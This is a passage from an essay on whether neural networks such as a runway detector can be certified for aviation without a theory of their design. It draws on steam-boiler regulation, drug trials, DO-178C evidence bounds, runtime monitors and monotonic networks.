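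Neither man was discussing certification. LeCun was defending researchers who use a method before anyone can explain it. In research, a failed method mostly wastes time. The runway developer could agree with LeCun and still have only trial results to show an assessor.

More recent writers often combine the two positions. Simon and colleagues write that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science", but also cite steam engines and aircraft as technologies that led to their own theories. They add that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. In 2025, Wilson argued instead that existing theory already explains much of what people find mysterious.

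LeCun still puts performance first. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that learned models can make useful predictions without explaining anything, and credits automatic emergency braking based on convolutional networks with 40% fewer frontal collisions. He cites a 2015 study of low-speed braking in rear-end crashes, but many early systems of that kind relied on lasers or radar. Even if the figure is right for neural networks, it measures an average benefit. When an emergency brake misses a hazard, the driver is usually no worse off than without it, so a brake that works some of the time can still save lives. The same reasoning does not apply to an aircraft that depends on a runway detector, because a detector failure can put the aircraft in danger.

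### Steam engines and burst boilers

Hanin made the same comparison in 2019, when he told Quanta Magazine that great trains came before the theory but rockets needed it. The safety record of early steam power is less encouraging. Watt limited the harm a failure could do by keeping his engines close to atmospheric pressure. He opposed high-pressure steam, but others used it. In 1803 one of Richard Trevithick's high-pressure boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed four men. He then added a lead plug that would melt and release the steam if the water ran low. Like a run-time monitor, the plug caught one kind of failure without any theory of the engine, but it couldn't help if a weak plate gave way.

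John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) cites an official estimate of 233 explosions on American steamboats between 1816 and 1848, with more than 2,500 deaths. In 1852 Congress limited the pressure in steamboat boilers and required a yearly test of each boiler at one and a half times its working pressure. Deaths from explosions fell in the following years, but the law didn't cover factories. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts soon wrote its own boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915.

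Thermodynamics was about 65 years old by then, so its absence can't explain why explosions continued. It describes how much work an engine can get from heat, whereas boilers killed people when their walls broke. A much simpler formula gives the highest safe pressure for a cylindrical boiler:

p = S·t·E / (R·F)

S is the strength of the plate, t its thickness, E the strength of the seams as a fraction of the plate's, R the boiler's radius and F a safety factor, which the 1915 code set at five. For a boiler with a radius of 75 centimetres, made of plate 12 millimetres thick with a strength of 380 million pascals and seams 80% as strong as the plate, the limit is about ten times atmospheric pressure.

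The yearly test relies on the same relation. Stress in the wall rises with pressure, so a boiler that holds 15 atmospheres will also hold 10, until rust or wear weakens it. Nobody knows whether the runway detector's errors grow steadily as fog thickens, so testers who see it find the runway in thick fog can't conclude that it will find the runway in thin fog.

Steam engines therefore support LeCun's view of invention, but they also support the premise that safety depends partly on reasons for a design. The evidence for that premise isn't conclusive, since better steel, insurers' inspections and trained operators also made boilers safer. Engineers understood how pressure relates to wall thickness long before explosions became rare, but this knowledge did little good until someone made builders use it.

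### Medicines without a known mechanism

Medicines are a harder case for the premise, because regulators approve them for serious illnesses based on trials. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out its main mechanism until 1971. American law requires drug makers to show that a drug works, but not to explain how.

The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) shows what trials can miss. It went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial with 2,586 patients. Those taking the drug had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 for those on a placebo. The difference is about eight events per ten million hours of use. That is some 800 times the level A ceiling for aircraft, though not all of these events were fatal and each affected one person. Even at that rate, the harm took years to establish.

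In this case, knowledge of the mechanism had given an early warning. In 1999 Garret FitzGerald and colleagues reported that drugs of Vioxx's type suppress a substance that restrains blood clotting. The finding didn't prove that Vioxx was dangerous, but it gave researchers a specific harm to look for.

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen asks why people call deep learning alchemy when medicine also works with incomplete explanations. One of his answers is that mature sciences can usually assign a question to a level, such as the cell or the molecule. With a network, it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from single neurons, the interaction of layers, the optimiser or the data. An engineer investigating why the runway detector fails in glare therefore has no obvious place to start, whereas FitzGerald's group could study one substance in the blood.

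Medicines without a known mechanism are tolerable for several other reasons. Patients accept a risk because they expect to benefit, and a doctor can stop the treatment. The molecule on sale is also the one tested in the trials, whereas retraining a detector is more like changing the molecule. Most importantly, the harms that regulators must weigh are often common enough to measure. Medicine therefore shows that test results can be enough without an explanation when people tolerate fairly high failure rates, as at levels C and D, but it doesn't show this for level A.

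### The evidence behind conventional standards

The premise also assumes that documented reasons make conventional software safer, which some critics say nobody has demonstrated. Michael Holloway of NASA notes in *Explicate '78* (2015) that DO-178C doesn't directly explain how its objectives achieve their purpose. John Rushby of SRI International argues in *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (2011) that the standards seem to work, but for unclear reasons. No one has measured how far the failure rate falls when a project moves from level C to level A.

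Good records also can't protect an aircraft from a bad requirement. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software largely did what its requirements specified. If the benefits of the conventional process are uncertain, holding networks to the same standard may seem unfair.

Rushby and Bev Littlewood have suggested how the process might help. Careful development can't directly show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, but it can give engineers some confidence, q, that the program has no dangerous faults at all. Suppose the program then runs for T hours without failing. However often a faulty version would fail, the probability of a failure in the next hour is at most

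(1 − q) / (2.72 × q × T)

If q is 99%, about four million failure-free hours bring this below one in a billion. Testing alone would need three billion hours for level A, although that figure is for 95% confidence and so isn't strictly comparable.

An engineer who has read every line of the gear warning's code might reasonably be 99% sure it contains no dangerous fault. Nobody can say this about the runway detector, because its developer already knows it misplaces some corners. For the detector alone, q is practically zero and the formula gives no useful limit. This is a better reason to treat networks differently than the fact that they break the usual procedure. But the critics still have a point, because the 99% is a judgement that nobody has checked against failure data.

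### Reasons that developers do have

The premise that developers lack reasons is too strong if taken literally. They can derive shared weights from a symmetry, and they have a rule for adjusting the learning rate as a network gets wider. A commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* compares the field with astronomy before astronomers could predict the sun's fate. Astronomers already knew the sun's composition, its source of energy and how the mass, brightness and temperature of stars are related. In the commenter's view, deep learning theorists in 2016 knew little more than how well networks performed. By 2026 they also had scaling laws, which resemble the relations between stellar properties, and a rough theory of very large networks, but still no counterpart to the sun's composition or source of energy.

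The missing theory may also be one of problems rather than networks. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argues that theories of networks are already sophisticated, so their failure to help with the largest models suggests that the difficulty lies in the data. Writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work this out from the tasks' loss functions. The reviewer replies that the learner must matter too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, and doubts that an adequate explanation has to exist.

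The missing description of the problem would affect any runway detector, but the lack of known limits is specific to the network. If engineers wrote a detector by hand, its code might find edges, join them into lines and pick out a four-sided shape, and every step would have a reason and a trace link. Glare could still hide an edge, and the engineers couldn't calculate how often, because they would have no better definition of a runway in pixels than the network's developer has. However, they could see from the code that the edge finder needs a certain contrast, and they could test images with contrast just above and below that level.

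### Where tests, proofs and monitors are enough

The premise that other evidence can't fill the gap is false for some small networks, where engineers don't need reasons for the design. Five inputs with 256 possible values each have about 1.1 trillion combinations. A processor that checks 100 million combinations a second would finish in about three hours. If the developer also has a table of right answers, as the PYCASX team does, it makes no difference to safety why the network has six layers. Proof tools can do something similar for inputs that vary continuously, as they did for ACAS Xu.

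A monitor can also be enough when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a network plans a drone's route between buildings on a reliable map. Ordinary code can measure the distance from every part of the route to every building and reject a route that passes too close. Littlewood and Rushby studied pairs of this kind in a 2012 paper on two-channel systems. Their result implies that

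P(undetected dangerous route) ≤ P(network plans a dangerous route) × P(monitor has a gap)

We can multiply the chance that the network plans a dangerous route by the chance that the monitor's check has a gap, because whether a gap exists doesn't depend on which route the network proposes. We couldn't do this with two networks that share errors. If the network plans a dangerous route once in 1,000 flights and engineers are 99.9% sure that the check is complete, the chance that the drone flies a dangerous route is at most one in a million per flight. The drone also needs a safe fallback when the monitor rejects a route, such as hovering.

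This arrangement moves the burden of assurance from the network to the monitor, the map and the safe response. That helps a great deal if all three are simple. For the runway detector, a complete monitor would have to know where the runway is, which is what the detector is supposed to find. A radio landing beam could provide that information at some airports, but an airline would want the detector most at airports without one. The premise is therefore strongest for networks that interpret images or other sensor data and whose outputs can't be checked against an independent source.

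Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as ways to gain early experience with AI. Such flights could reveal faults and give engineers better estimates of how often networks fail. But they would add little to the case for level A, which needs far more hours than any test fleet could fly.

### A theory for the worst case

If a theory predicted a network's average error from its design and data, the developer could properly explain to an assessor why the runway detector has 50 layers. But the developer would still need almost as much evidence about rare failures.

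Learning mechanics is modelled on physics, where averages are often enough. LeCun's example of a good abstraction is the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure without tracking individual molecules. Engineers can safely ignore the molecules because a litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion of them, which keeps chance variations in its pressure below one part in a hundred billion. The average error over all runway images does not show that a particular landing will be safe, because each landing depends on the few images from that approach.

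Cryptography has a theory, and it deals with worst cases because an attacker will look for any input that works. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) also compares cryptography to alchemy, but only as it was before the work of Claude Shannon and of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. Inventors of ciphers used to rely largely on their own failure to break them. Modern cryptographers define what an attacker can do and what counts as a break. For some systems, they then prove that any successful attack would also solve a mathematical problem widely believed to be hard. The theory doesn't cover everything, since confidence in the most widely used ciphers still comes mainly from decades of failed attacks.

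Some network designs already guarantee a property for every input. If all the weights are zero or positive and the activation function never decreases, raising an input can never lower the output. Suppose such a network estimates the wear on an engine part from its temperature, load and running hours, and must raise an alarm whenever all three exceed stated limits. If it raises the alarm with all three exactly at their limits, it will also do so for every higher combination. The developer can trace the restriction on the weights to the requirement. This method doesn't work for the runway detector, because glare isn't one of its inputs. Glare appears only as a pattern across thousands of pixels, and no restriction on the signs of the weights would order those patterns from easy to hard.
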